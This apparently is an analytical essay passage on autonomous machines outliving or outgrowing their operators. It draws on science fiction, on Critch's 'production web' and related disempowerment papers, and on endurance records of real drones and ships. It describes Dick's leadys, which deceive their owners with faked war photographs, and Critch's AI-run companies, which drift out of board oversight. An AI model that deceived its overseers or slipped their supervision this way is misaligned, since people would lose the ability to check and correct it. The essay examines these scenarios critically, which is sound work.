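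After all that time, the berserkers still have orders to destroy life. If small copying errors had built up and selection had acted on them, one would expect some berserkers by now to be staying in quiet orbits and drawing power from starlight instead of attacking defended planets. Strict copying would explain why they aren't, and would make the series an extreme case of machines that keep following their last orders.

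In the video game *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017), by the Dutch studio Guerrilla Games, a company sells war robots that build more robots, take over enemy machines and can burn living matter as fuel. One swarm stops responding to orders after an unexplained fault. The company left no back door, and engineers cannot break the robots' encryption before the swarm consumes all life on Earth. They plan to leave behind an artificial intelligence that will finish breaking the encryption after everyone is dead, shut down the robots and restore life.

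This disaster requires a single fault at the beginning. After that, more accurate copying makes the outcome worse, because each new robot refuels and ignores commands exactly as the first one did. A fleet that reproduces can therefore be dangerous without evolving. But its behaviour would stay the same from year to year, so survivors who found a weakness in one robot could use it against the others, an advantage they would lose if the fleet evolved.

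### What selection needs

Selection can act on machines only if three conditions hold at once. The machines must copy themselves, the copies must vary in ways they pass on to their own copies, and those variations must affect how many copies each machine makes, whether by helping it survive or by speeding up its work.

Suppose one of a thousand self-copying machines has a fault that lets it make 10 per cent more copies per generation than the others. The ratio of faulty machines to sound ones starts at 1 to 999 and is multiplied by 1.1 each generation. The faulty line makes up half of the fleet when 1.1ⁿ = 999, after about 73 generations. If a machine needs a year to build its successors, that takes a human lifetime. The calculation is the same whether the faulty machine has a slightly more efficient solar panel or skips a safety check that slows production.

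The twelve patrol drones fail the first condition, so they would never evolve. A fleet of perfect copies would not evolve either, because it fails the second. Copying accuracy is the biggest difference between machines and living things. Cells check their DNA as they copy it, but some errors slip through, and every human child carries dozens of new mutations. Engineers can make machines copy far more accurately. A parent machine can compute a checksum, a short number derived from every bit of its program and drawings, and send it along with them. The copy computes the same number from what it has received, and if the two differ, it discards the file and requests another. With a well-designed 256-bit checksum, a random error has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of going unnoticed, which is too small for one to slip through by chance in any fleet that could fit on Earth.

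A machine's body is harder to check for errors than a file. A worn lathe may cut slightly inaccurate parts for a new lathe, which may then repeat the error. But if every machine measures the parts it makes against the drawings, a machine with a bent arm still builds new machines with straight arms.

Error checking has a larger gap, because a checksum compares the copy with its parent, which may already differ from what people approved. If a drone has learned to classify harvesters as tanks and passes on its memory along with its program, the copy will make the same mistake and still pass the check. In "Second Variety", a machine posing as a soldier called Klaus says that an ash-coloured lizard proves Lysenko right. Trofim Lysenko was a Soviet agronomist who taught that living things pass on traits they acquire. He was wrong about crops, but machines that shared their memories in this way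 would behave much as he claimed, and they could change faster than animals do.

Designers could close this gap by building every copy from one locked master file and starting it with an empty memory. Armies would have their own reasons to do this, since they already protect weapon software against tampering. It would not work for a fleet like the one in "Second Variety", because a factory allowed to alter its own drawings creates variation on purpose. The checking equipment might also break. A damaged machine could then send out altered copies, and if the alteration also disabled their checks, that line could vary freely. This seems very unlikely among a few thousand machines over a few decades, but it is hard to rule out among billions of machines over millions of years.

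### Lem's case for small and simple machines

Stanisław Lem allows his machines the millions of years. In *The Invincible* (1964), a spaceship of that name lands on the planet Regis III to find out what happened to a sister ship, the Condor. The crew meet clouds of tiny metal "flies" that can reduce a person to the mental state of an infant. One of the scientists, Lauda, offers a hypothesis about where they came from. Hayles (2020), in *Stanisław Lem's Prescient Vision of Artificial Life*, a foreword to the novel, sets it out. A ship from another system landed millions of years ago, and its passengers died, but their machines did not. The machines then competed with the planet's native life and with one another, and the flies won. (The passengers may have been fleeing a supernova, according to EBSCO's plot summary.)

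Lem has several reasons for making the winning machines on Regis III less intelligent than their rivals. The machines there live on sunlight, and a smaller machine needs less energy. Geometry gives this some support, because a machine one tenth as long collects a hundredth of the sunlight but weighs only a thousandth as much, so it has ten times as much light for each gram. Hayles points out that a swarm can also lose many machines without harm because they are nearly identical and easy to replace.

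The flies can also attack together by producing electromagnetic fields that disrupt complicated brains, whether living or robotic. *'The Invincible' by Stanisław Lem* (2019), a review on a personal blog, explains that each fly is too simple for the radiation to affect it. Acting together doesn't require much intelligence either. Hayles cites computer simulations in which each fish in a school responds only to the four or five nearest to it, under rules that take up a few lines of code.

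These reasons are not equally good. The point about fields depends on a weapon Lem invented, and a different weapon might favour large machines with thick armour. The point about sunlight works for a machine that mostly rests. One that flies and fights must store energy for the night, and a tiny machine has little room for a battery. But the idea that simple machines outlast complicated ones has support outside the novel, since a plain landmine outlasts the more elaborate CAPTOR. Similarly, in "Second Variety", one blast disables most of the claws, and Tasso supposes this is because they are delicate and highly organised.

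Lem's reasoning also implies that selection would not necessarily favour weapons, because it favours whatever survives. A missile is heavy, takes material and energy to make, and does not help a drone build a copy of itself. A line of drones that lost its missiles through a copying error might well multiply faster than the others. Lem's flies do attack the crew, but the blog review describes this as an instinctive response to anything they find threatening. The descendants of an abandoned army might end up more like locusts than soldiers. They could still ruin a settlement, for instance by stripping the copper from its wiring, even if nothing in their programming identified people as targets.

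Brown (2026), in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, says Lem thought machine intelligence in general would come from evolution, not design, and credits him with anticipating deep learning, the training method behind present AI systems. The comparison holds only in part, because in training people choose how to score the versions and discard those that do badly, which is closer to breeding dogs than to what happens on Regis III. Such training would normally end when the people who ran it were gone.

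### Reproduction has to come first

Selection cannot give machines the ability to reproduce, because it works only on things that already reproduce. If Lauda is right, the machines that landed on Regis III could build other machines from the start, or gained that ability before the last of them wore out. Hayles says that Lem meets this requirement only minimally, by supposing that the machines could manufacture themselves with modifications, and that he was clearly not interested in the details. She adds that the mathematician John von Neumann faced a similar problem in his work on self-reproducing machines, and imagined metal parts floating on a lake that could assemble themselves. An abandoned fleet would have no such supply of parts, so something would have to dig the ore, smelt it and turn it into motors and chips.

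Selection cannot lead a fleet gradually to self-replication, because a fleet that can make only ninety-nine of the hundred parts it needs leaves no copies for selection to favour. Repair isn't a first step towards multiplying either. If the patrol drones could mend one another with parts from broken ones, each repair would use up a drone, and the fleet would shrink from twelve to six and then to three.

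However, people could give machines the ability to reproduce. In both "Autofac" and *Horizon Zero Dawn*, engineers build machines that reproduce because they expect a war to cut off supplies. This origin is more believable than Lem's, and it means the danger depends mostly on what the operators built before they died. No army is known to have a drone that can make another drone from ore.

It is easier to imagine a halfway case, in which a factory builds every part of a drone except the chips and takes those from a warehouse that people filled before the collapse. The drones would multiply for a while, and the copies might vary. But if a fleet of a thousand doubled in each generation and each new drone took one chip, the fleet would use up a million stored chips in about ten generations, long before the faulty line, with its 10 per cent advantage, could take over.

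## The view that machines keep working for people who are gone

A factory that builds drones for a dead army is dangerous because of what it makes, but most automated machines do harmless jobs, such as baking bread, pumping water or sweeping floors. A less violent view of abandonment is that they would keep doing those jobs for people who no longer exist. Like abandoned weapons, they would be following standing orders. But an order to cook breakfast is meant to benefit somebody, so a machine that carries it out perfectly after that person has died achieves nothing.

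The older stories treat machines that keep working for people who are gone as sad or even comforting, and their machines do fairly little harm. Writers on AI risk have since built an argument on the same image, in which the machines' ordinary work kills the people.

### Servants with nobody to serve

In Ray Bradbury's "There Will Come Soft Rains" (1950), an automated house is the only one left standing in a Californian city after a nuclear explosion. The flash charred one outside wall except where the family's bodies shielded it, leaving the outlines of a man mowing the lawn, a woman picking flowers and two children playing with a ball. The house still calls the family to breakfast, cooks for four, runs their baths and in the evening reads aloud a poem about how nature would hardly notice if humanity died out.

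Nobody eats the breakfast, so each morning the house scrapes it into the sink and washes it away, removing the evidence that it went uneaten. The stove runs by the clock and the cleaning machines respond to dirt, but nothing in the house checks whether anyone eats the food. A rule that shut off the stove after three untouched breakfasts would have ended the routine within a week.

The family's dog comes home, thin and covered in sores, and the front door recognises it and opens. The stove is making pancakes behind the closed kitchen door. The dog smells them but cannot get in, and it dies. Robot mice carry its body to the incinerator. The house also asks passing foxes and cats for a password and shuts its windows when they don't give one. It would presumably have treated a hungry human stranger the same way, so a service can keep running after a collapse and still be useless to the survivors.

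That night a falling branch breaks a window and spills cleaning fluid over the stove. The house uses water on the fire until its supply runs out. It had already used much of the reserve to run baths and wash dishes for people who were gone.

Adrian Tchaikovsky's novel *Service Model* (2024) follows a robot valet, Charles, who cuts his owner's throat while shaving him and has no idea why. Even before the murder, much of his task list was pointless, such as laying out travelling clothes for a man who no longer travelled. He leaves to have his fault diagnosed and to look for another household that needs a valet. He crosses a country with very few people left, where other robots still queue, guard and file to no purpose.

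Bradbury's house needs only a clock to keep going, while Charles needs an employer and goes looking for one. Survivors would find a machine like Charles much more useful than the house, but so would the first bandit to give it an order. A weapon that checks signatures refuses the bandit, but it also refuses a colonel who has lost his key. Abandoned valets should probably be easy to take over, and abandoned armed drones nearly impossible.

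### Machines that judge what people need

*The Defenders* (Dick, 1953) gives the machines far more judgment. The United States and the Soviet Union have been at war for eight years. Everyone lives deep underground and makes weapons for robots called leadys, which are supposed to be fighting on the radioactive surface. Then Franks, an American security officer, finds no radiation on a leady that has just come down. He leads a party up the tunnel, and at sunrise they see forests, farmhouses and a windmill. The war ended as soon as the people went below.

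The leadys had analysed the war before continuing it, and concluded that its only purpose was to give people somewhere to direct their hatred. They destroy each weapon as it arrives, and send down photographs of scale models of ruined cities as news. The real San Francisco is intact. One leady explains that they are caretakers, that "the owners have left for a time", and that the streets, gardens and water mains must be in order when they return.

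These machines have recipients for their service, and they serve them by disobeying them. The people underground are the ones whose work goes to nobody, since for eight years they have built guns that robots scrap on delivery. (In *NieR: Automata* the forgery runs the other way, with androids inventing the humans who give them orders.)

Dick writes the story so that the leadys are right. As soon as Franks sees the valley, he plans to use the discovery against the Soviets. The leadys cannot injure humans, so they don't fire back when frightened soldiers shoot them, and they prevent a return to war by melting the tunnel shut. But nobody underground could have checked any of this. Robots that had taken the surface for themselves could have sent down the same photographs and false air samples. Franks discovered the truth only because the leadys had neglected to contaminate one of their messengers.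 There is also an odd gap in the leadys' caretaking, since one of them tells the stranded soldiers that there is no food for them.

Roger Zelazny's "For a Breath I Tarry" (1966) takes place long after the last human has died. Two computers, Solcom in orbit and Divcom deep underground, both claim the authority to rebuild the Earth and obstruct each other. Either would obey a human, but none are left to settle the dispute. Frost, a machine that Solcom built to run the northern half of the world, studies humans as a hobby. He eventually grows a human body and moves his mind into it. His first human experiences are fear and despair. Solcom and Divcom accept him as a man and offer to serve him.

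The machines remain obedient to humans thousands of years after the last one died because they serve a kind of being rather than a particular person. Anything that fits their description of a human can therefore command them. A loyal machine needs a stored description of whom to serve, much as an autonomous weapon needs one of whom to attack, and either description can be wrong. Frost fits Solcom's description by actually becoming human, but a simpler imitation might have worked just as well.

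### An economy with nobody in it

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom extends the empty house to a whole civilisation. He imagines a society richer and more technologically advanced than any today, in which no being is conscious or has a welfare that matters morally. He calls it a Disneyland without children. He argues that competition among digital minds could produce such a society. If software that feels nothing does some kinds of work more cheaply than minds that feel, it could replace them one task at a time until nobody is left to enjoy the results.

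Bostrom's picture depends on whether the machines are conscious. If they were conscious and their lives went well, many members of the society would benefit from it, even with every human dead. No agreed test exists for machine consciousness, so a visitor might not be able to tell whether any of the machines were conscious.

In L Rudolf L's story "A Disneyland Without Children" (2023), machines keep working on a planet whose people are gone. Alice and Charlie come from another star to the planet, which turns out to be Earth, looking for help against a danger to their own world. They find the land covered by a grid of grey factories with solar panels on the roofs. One assembly line makes purple plush animals with black eyes. Trucks carry clothes from warehouse to warehouse until other machines recycle them, and new electric cars are scrapped without ever being driven. When Charlie taps a data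 cable, he finds polite emails about furniture orders. In a cave by the sea, the visitors discover a skeleton beside a cabinet of records.

Several readers asked who was buying all these goods. A mine that buys trucks and a truck factory that buys steel can keep each other in business without human customers, because each needs what the other makes. A toy factory can't join that loop, and with its buyers dead it would go bankrupt in an ordinary market. The toys make sense only if purchasing programs still have money and orders to spend it, which would make them much like Bradbury's stove. They are probably the least likely part of the story, though the most memorable. L Rudolf L conceded that this exact scenario is unlikely but thought the general type of failure quite plausible.

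### Critch's production web

The argument underneath such stories appears most fully in Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" means that many powerful AI systems exist at once and none of them rules the rest. Critch, an AI researcher who once worked as an algorithmic stock trader, calls his imagined network of automated companies the "production web". It develops in roughly these steps:

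1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language with planning. Software firms turn it into "management assistants", and managers find that the assistants can direct their staff for them.
2. Companies that keep slower human managers lose ground to those that don't, so companies in nearly every industry automate.
3. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade with one another. So do manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, given materials, electricity, a site and a few 3D printers. As a group, these companies need nothing from anyone outside it.
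4. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, machines replace all the human workers at most of the companies, who leave with generous retirement packages.
5. Human-run banks cannot keep up with the pace of trade. The companies switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose their paper trail.
6. People enjoy a flood of very cheap goods. American competition law asks mainly whether consumers are better off, so it gives prosecutors no case. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the machines are serving people or just appeasing them.
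7. People finally realise that the companies' goals conflict with human survival. By then they depend on the companies for basic needs, and the facilities are well defended. The companies no longer have to please anyone, and they use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans cannot live.

In this account, each company aims, loosely speaking, to produce as much as it can in its own industry, and no machine hates people or plans to kill them.

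Critch then retells the story with the steps in a different order, but the ending stays the same. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, the banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom. The stricter countries then relax their rules or fall behind. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends to reach its result regardless of who carries out which step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, whoever is in front. In the production web, competitive pressure keeps the process heading toward the same result. Reforming one company would achieve little, because another would take over its role.

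The fastest version begins with trading programs and ends, in its second year, with factories that build factories. Each takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its resources run out. Critch notes the resemblance to "Autofac". His numbers are almost certainly too high. If every factory took up a square kilometre and kept building, the total would grow sixfold each day, and the descendants of a single factory would cover all the land on Earth in less than eleven days. In Critch's account these events take months, so something other than assembly time, such as ore, power or transport, must be limiting the factories. The whole argument depends on whether machines could supply those things for themselves.

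The last step is also more plausible in some parts than in others. The atmosphere holds roughly a million billion tonnes of oxygen, and burning fuel at today's rate would take some 30,000 years to use it up. To use it up within a lifetime, the web would have to burn fuel several hundred times as fast as industry does now, and it would run out of fuel first. It could take farmland and fresh water far more easily, and people would starve long before they ran out of oxygen.

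### Which comes first, the collapse or the service

In Bradbury's story, a bomb kills the family, and the house keeps making breakfast afterwards. Shutting the house down at the moment of the explosion would not have saved them. Zelazny's humans are also long gone before his machines begin to quarrel over how to serve them. In the production web, by contrast, nothing has collapsed when the trouble starts. The power is on and the shops are full, and people die because the companies keep doing what they did the year before.

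"Autofac" falls between the two. A war comes first, but what keeps the survivors poor is that the factories never stop supplying them.

In Critch's story, the operators of the production web are alive and still have authority over the machines, but they can't use it because shutting down the machines would also shut off their food and water. Board members can telephone their companies throughout, so a safeguard that activates only when messages stop would not protect people. The production web therefore doesn't fit the cases of a broken link, a broken command or the death of the operators.

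It also matters for interpreting the ruins. Alice and Charlie can't learn by watching the assembly lines whether the factories killed their customers or kept running after the customers had died from another cause, so they need the records in the cave.

### Whether owners, customers and governments would step in

Critch's story requires a great many people to do nothing effective for years while their lives are at stake. Other AI researchers, including Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano, challenged him on this soon after he published it.

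They first argued that a company whose software did what its shareholders wanted could automate just as fully, trade just as quickly and spend the proceeds on people. Competition forces companies to produce efficiently, but it doesn't determine what happens to the profits. Suppose owners who want nothing but growth reinvest 99 per cent of their income, while a more humane group reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on human needs. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share reinvested, by the time the first group is 10,000 times richer, the second is about 6,900 times richer and can easily feed everyone. On this view, if a company's machines let its shareholders starve, the fault lies in the machines, which never reliably did what the shareholders wanted, and competition at most explains why somebody released them too early.

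Customers might also resist. A reviewer who admires the post and assigns it to everyone they mentor in the field was unconvinced by Critch's assumption that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. The reviewer argues that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers can object to what they are offered. The reviewer seems right that this could slow the process, but it is a weaker reason to think the process would stop, because Critch's customers get free or very cheap goods and have little to complain about until late in the story.

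Governments are the most serious obstacle. At the time of the debate, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion a year and China over $14 trillion, out of a world total of about $130 trillion, so a handful of governments controlled about two fifths of the world economy. They have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less pressing than preventing their own extinction. Their AI advisers, if honest, would warn them of the danger. Nuclear powers have so far avoided destroying one another, and governments would have a similar incentive here.

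Critch's post answers part of this. In the version where governments demand reports, some citizens appeal for a shutdown, but officials find no way to carry one out without a civil war against the companies and the people who rely on them for survival. There is little legal basis for acting earlier, when the harm is still in the future and the benefits are already available in stores.

In the discussion that followed, Critch gave a fuller reply about how boards lose control. At first, a company's automated chief executive meets the board regularly so that the board can check it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, and it loses business to rivals that hold fewer of them. The board therefore tells the machine to stop asking. It may warn them that its decisions will drift further from their wishes, but they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer that all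 of them slowed down together, but they fail to agree, and antitrust law may be an obstacle. Each machine has obeyed its owners at every stage. Critch also treats loyalty as a matter of degree. Software that acts as its owners wish 9,999 times out of 10,000 will still go against them about a hundred times in a million decisions, with nobody checking any more.

The critics replied that a machine that predicts its work will kill its owners, and carries on because they have stopped checking, isn't loyal in any useful sense. Much of the dispute is about what a company must provide to keep people safe. If that is mainly food, housing and clean water, the reinvestment sum shows that a rich company could pay for them and still compete. But supervision takes human time, which money can't speed up enough for a board that meets once a month to follow a company that makes thousands of deals an hour.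 Critch's case is therefore stronger on supervision than on resources. But his argument requires both supervision and the supply of resources to fail nearly everywhere, since one large country with well-supervised companies and its own farmland would have survivors.

Later writers have focused on why institutions would stop serving people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from companies to states and culture. They point out that these institutions have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Once machines fill those roles, the institutions can drift away from human interests without any machine trying to seize power. L Rudolf L and Luke Drago (2025) make a related case in *The Intelligence Curse*, which compares a state funded by AI with one funded by oil. A government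 that gets its revenue from oil can neglect its citizens' schooling and ignore their complaints, and one that gets its revenue from automated companies might do the same.

This weakens, but doesn't remove, the expectation that governments would step in. Norway has done well with oil for half a century, largely because it was already a working democracy when it found the oil, with voters who could demand a share. If the comparison holds, people would need to secure their claim on the automated companies while those companies still depended on them.

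## The view that machines soon stop, and how long they can run

The companies in Critch's production web can outlive their customers because, as a group, they make everything they need. No real group of machines comes close to that. Sceptics about abandoned fleets argue that because people supply the energy, spare parts, software and factories, the machines would stop once the people were gone, most of them within days. On this view, most of the killer robots that survivors of a collapse came across would no longer work.

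### What machines get from people

Energy would usually run out first. Solar panels could replace the patrol drone's diesel generator, but somebody would have to clear dust and snow off them, and the drone's battery would still age. A lithium-ion pack typically loses about a fifth of its capacity over several hundred to a thousand full charges, and a drone that flies at dawn and dusk would reach a thousand in about sixteen months.

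Spare parts come from much further away. A small electric motor needs bearings, fine copper wire and strong magnets made with rare-earth metals, which come mostly from refineries in China. The drone's processor might come from a factory in Taiwan whose most advanced machines each have over 100,000 parts and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. A well-stocked barracks could go without deliveries for a year or two, but the drones would still need a technician to fit the parts.

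Software doesn't wear out, but it often relies on services that people run. Ground crews send GPS satellites fresh data about their clocks and orbits, usually at least once a day. If the crews stopped, the satellites would keep transmitting, but positions calculated from their signals would become less accurate over weeks and months. A drone that relied on them would begin to miss its landing pad well before the satellites failed. Driverless vehicles can also need people, as when taxis in San Francisco stalled during a power cut in December 2025.

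Designers can remove any one of these needs. A camera can guide the drone to its pad without GPS, for example. The sceptic's best point is that removing one need does little, because the machine has to have everything at once. If it depends on twenty things, each with a 95 per cent chance of lasting a year, the chance that all twenty last the year is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Over five years it falls below 1 per cent. Making one of the twenty unbreakable raises the one-year figure only to 38 per cent. (The sum assumes that the twenty fail independently and that none has a backup.)

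### Forster's Machine and Weisman's empty city

E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) describes a future in which people live alone in underground cells, and one worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, light and conversation. A part of it called the Mending Apparatus repairs the rest. When Kuno tells his mother, Vashti, that the Machine is stopping, she laughs.

The faults start small. Gasping noises spoil the music, the bathwater begins to stink and the artificial fruit goes mouldy. People complain to a committee, get used to each defect and stop complaining. Then one day the beds fail to appear all over the world, and the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. The air and light get worse, then partly recover. Finally the whole communication system breaks down without warning, the power station in France begins to fail, and the people underground die.

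Forster traces the breakdown to the way people have divided up their knowledge. The "master brains" who understood the whole Machine are dead. They left full directions, and each of their successors mastered a portion, but the better a man knew his own duties, "the less he understood the duties of his neighbour". The Machine's operators are still alive when it fails, so the story fits a breakdown of command better than human extinction. It suggests that survivors cannot keep a complex system going if none of them knows how its parts fit together.

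It also contains an obvious objection to Dick's self-repairing gun, which is that repair machines need repair as well. The objection is strong but not conclusive. Two repair machines that could each mend the other would get round it, provided they never failed together and never ran out of parts. Forster's civilisation has only one Mending Apparatus. (Vashti's door, like the jail in "Dumb Waiter", outlasts the system around it, because it works on a simple hinge with no connection to the power station.)

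In *The World Without Us* (2007), the journalist Alan Weisman asks engineers and biologists what would happen if every human vanished overnight and everything else stayed in place. Pumps normally remove about 13 million gallons (50 million litres) of water a day from the New York subway. Without people, the power soon fails, the pumps stop, and the tunnels flood within days. Years later, the streets above begin to cave in. Bronze statues and plastic, which have no moving parts and need no power, are among the things that last longest in the book.

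The machines in Weisman's scenario fail quickly, even though nobody has bombed anything and every fuel tank is as full as it was the day before. But the designers of subways and power stations assumed that staff would always be there. A fleet designed to run without people might last much longer, so the fairest test is to look at machines built for endurance.

### How long real machines have run

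Small battery drones have the shortest running times. In 2018 Turchin estimated that they could fly for about ten minutes and travel one or two kilometres. Manufacturers of current camera drones typically advertise flight times of thirty to forty-five minutes. New Atlas' *Homemade solar drone smashes endurance record with 5+ hours aloft* describes two unofficial records by the hobbyist Luke Bell. One of his battery drones, with propellers a metre across, hovered for three and a half hours. His solar drone flew for just over five hours, until he got tired and landed it. Bell built both drones purely for endurance. A gust of wind ended an early flight of the solar design after three minutes.

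Turchin thought his self-charging drone, at perhaps 10 kilometres a day, would need several years to cross a continent and could not cross an ocean. The daily distance now looks low, because Bell expects a solar drone to manage hundreds of kilometres a day. A working life of several years is harder to believe, because the drone would have to take off and land by itself every day, in rain and mud and with leaves on its panels. There is no public record of a quadcopter doing that for even a few months.

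Fuelled aircraft stay up longer but can't refill themselves. The MQ-9 Reaper, an armed American drone, can fly for about 27 hours, and the larger Global Hawk for more than 30. In 2021 a small diesel-engined aircraft called Vanilla flew for just over eight days on one load of fuel. Once such an aircraft lands, it needs a ground crew before it can fly again, so each one in an abandoned fleet would get only one flight.

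Solar aircraft avoid this problem by charging batteries during the day and flying on them at night. Zephyr, built by the Airbus subsidiary AALTO, holds the record at 67 days, 6 hours and 52 minutes, according to AALTO's *Zephyr sets world record for longest continuous flight* (2025). AALTO had to ditch the aircraft in the Indian Ocean at the end of that flight, according to Aerospace America, and the previous prototype crashed in a storm while descending in 2022, after 64 days. AALTO's target is 200 days. In November 2026, New Atlas still used the 67 days as the benchmark in *Solar plane soars to 47,600 ft, on target to fly 100 hours*.

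Zephyr has a 25-metre wingspan and weighs only 70 kilograms, so it can carry little weaponry. It flies well in the thin air above most weather but badly in the turbulence below. Skydweller, a drone with a 72-metre wing that can carry 400 kilograms, is closer to something an army would arm. It flew for the US Navy in April 2026 and then stayed up to avoid a cold front. TASS's *Skydweller drone completes record 8-day flight* (2026), which relies on the maker's statement, reports that rough air drained its batteries on the way home, while everything else aboard worked normally. It came down in the Gulf of Mexico after 192 hours and 14 minutes. Werner's *Heroic Final Flight Of The Skydweller Drone Lasted Eight Days* (2026) reports that it now lies on the seabed.

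Other flights in 2026 were also far shorter than Zephyr's. A solar airship flew for just over twelve days from New Mexico to the coast of Brazil, where its maker, Sceye (2026), deliberately ended the flight. In September Sceye announced a record-breaking round trip between the United States and Japan. The National's *Abu Dhabi firm breaks own record for longest autonomous flight* (2026) reports a 172-hour flight over Spain, the longest yet in European airspace. According to the article, aircraft of this type can hold their position for months, but this one has flown for only about seven days. Winter also limits flights, because short days leave less energy for longer nights.

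### Ships, gliders and floats

Machines at sea don't have to spend energy to stay afloat, so they should last longer than flying ones. For fast boats the difference is small so far. A US Navy T38 Devil Ray went about 400 nautical miles into the Pacific, held its position and came back by itself, with no escort. The trip lasted eight days, and Shephard Media's *SOF Week 2026* (2026) calls it a record for a fully autonomous mission.

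The USX-1 Defiant, a 55-metre ship built for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is designed to operate without a crew and has no bunks, kitchen or passageways. DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo* gives the design goal as up to one year at sea without human intervention. DARPA calls the approach "graceful degradation". The ship carries enough spare equipment to keep running as individual parts fail with no one to fix them, and it should still be able to make at least 15 knots at the end of the year. An engineer at Serco, the builder, said in Naval News' *Serco, DARPA Launch NOMARS USX-1 Defiant* that the aim was 90 per cent reliability over that time.

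Defiant's record so far is much shorter. In September 2025 it sailed 1,100 nautical miles down the Pacific coast in five days, and later that month it covered another 1,000. It then spent the winter in Long Beach while engineers modified it to improve reliability. By late March 2026 its software was in acceptance trials. In November Arc (2026), a supplier, announced that it was developing and integrating the ship's electrical system, and put its time at sea at up to 90 days. The year without people is therefore still a goal, and even 90 days would be much longer than any voyage DARPA has reported.

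The ship also needs fuel. DARPA has shown that another vessel can connect a hose and pump liquid across with nobody aboard Defiant, though the test used water. The method still needs people on the supplying vessel. *US destroyer practices at-sea drone refueling* (Barrett, 2026) describes another exercise that relied on a crew, in which the destroyer USS Chafee refuelled the uncrewed Seahawk.

The longest-lived machines at sea are slow. Redwing, an underwater glider that moves forward by changing its buoyancy to sink and rise, left Massachusetts in October 2025 to travel about 73,000 kilometres around the world. Its team expects the trip to take five years. Levanduski (2026), in *Autonomous Underwater Robot Begins Its 5+ Year Journey To Circumnavigate The Globe*, gives its average speed as 0.75 knots. At that speed the distance would take six years nonstop, so the plan presumably relies on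 ocean currents. It also includes stops at ports such as Cape Town, where people can service the glider. Five years is therefore only a planned duration, and even a completed trip would not show that Redwing could run that long without human help.

Drifting floats have a better record. The international Argo programme keeps about 4,000 of them in the oceans to measure temperature and salt. Each one drifts at a depth of a kilometre and comes up about every ten days to send its data to a satellite. A typical float lasts four or five years without maintenance. In space, where there is no weather or rust, NASA's two Voyager probes have run for more than 45 years on heat from decaying plutonium. Engineers on Earth have switched off some of their instruments to save power.

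Some of these figures understate what an abandoned machine could do, because operators usually end a flight early to get their equipment back. Others overstate it, because people picked the launch day, watched the forecasts, steered around storms and started with a freshly checked machine. Allowing for both, an armed aircraft left on its own would probably stop within hours or days, and an exceptional solar aircraft might last a few months. The machines that can last for years mostly drift and carry sensors no bigger than a bucket, so they would be very poorly suited to hunting.

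### Loss and replacement

How long a fleet can run depends on how long each machine lasts and on whether new machines replace those that are lost. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a fleet of 10,000 machines loses 10 per cent of its members every month and none are replaced. After t months, 10,000 × 0.9ᵗ are left, which is about 2,800 after one year and 18 after five.

Starting with more machines adds little to how long a fleet lasts. A fleet of 100,000 would take only 22 months longer than the fleet of 10,000 to shrink to the same size, though the country that abandoned it would have a far worse first year.

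Suppose a fleet of 10,000 machines loses 10 per cent of its numbers each month and gains new machines equal to 12 per cent. It would grow by 2 per cent a month and reach about 33,000 in five years. If it gained only 8 per cent, it would shrink to about 3,000 over the same period, and at 10 per cent its size would stay the same. Small differences in the replacement rate therefore lead to large differences in the size of the fleet after five years.

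Growth of this kind requires the machines to build one another, so that a bigger fleet also has more builders. An automatic factory with a fixed output instead brings the fleet to a fixed size. If the factory makes 500 machines a month and 10 per cent of the fleet is lost each month, the fleet settles at 5,000, where losses equal output, whether it starts with 10,000 machines or 100. When the factory breaks down, the fleet starts to decline again.

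People maintain the Argo fleet of ocean floats by replacing those that fail. Each float lasts about five years, so ships and aircraft have to drop roughly 800 new ones a year to keep the number near 4,000. If people stopped replacing them, most of the floats would stop transmitting within five years, even if nobody attacked them or switched them off.

The 10 per cent is a guess, and it may be far too high for a well-made machine. If Serco's 90 per cent means that nine ships in ten would still be working after a year, the loss is under 1 per cent a month. Of 10,000 such ships, about 5,900 would be left after five years, as long as they had fuel and were no more likely to fail in the fifth year than in the first. The second condition is unrealistic. Ships of the same model built at the same time tend to wear out at about the same time, so a real fleet would probably shrink slowly at first and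 then very fast.

### How near machines are to replacing themselves

In 1980 a NASA summer study, published as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, designed a factory for the Moon that would build copies of itself from lunar soil, using solar power. The first factory would weigh about 100 tonnes and take around a year to build another. The team thought the factory could make 90 to 96 per cent of its own parts. The rest, including electronic components and precision bearings, would come from Earth.

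NASA never built the factory. The difficulty lies in the last few per cent of parts, because even if factories made 96 per cent of the parts for each new one, the other 4 tonnes would have to come by rocket. If the number of factories doubled every year, the first ten years would take about 4,100 tonnes of deliveries.

Present machines are much further from copying themselves. Turchin lists RepRap, a 3D printer that prints the plastic parts for other printers, as an example of partial self-replication. People buy the motors, electronics, heater and metal rods, and assemble the printer by hand.

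The Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot (EATR), a DARPA-funded project from 2009, addressed only the energy supply. The military robot would gather twigs and grass and burn them in a steam engine. Its developers estimated that 150 pounds (68 kilograms) of plant matter would take it 100 miles. News reports claimed that it would eat corpses, but the developers replied that they had designed it to run on plants. The project did not lead to a robot that armies use. Such a robot could have refueled in any forest, but its engine would still have worn out.

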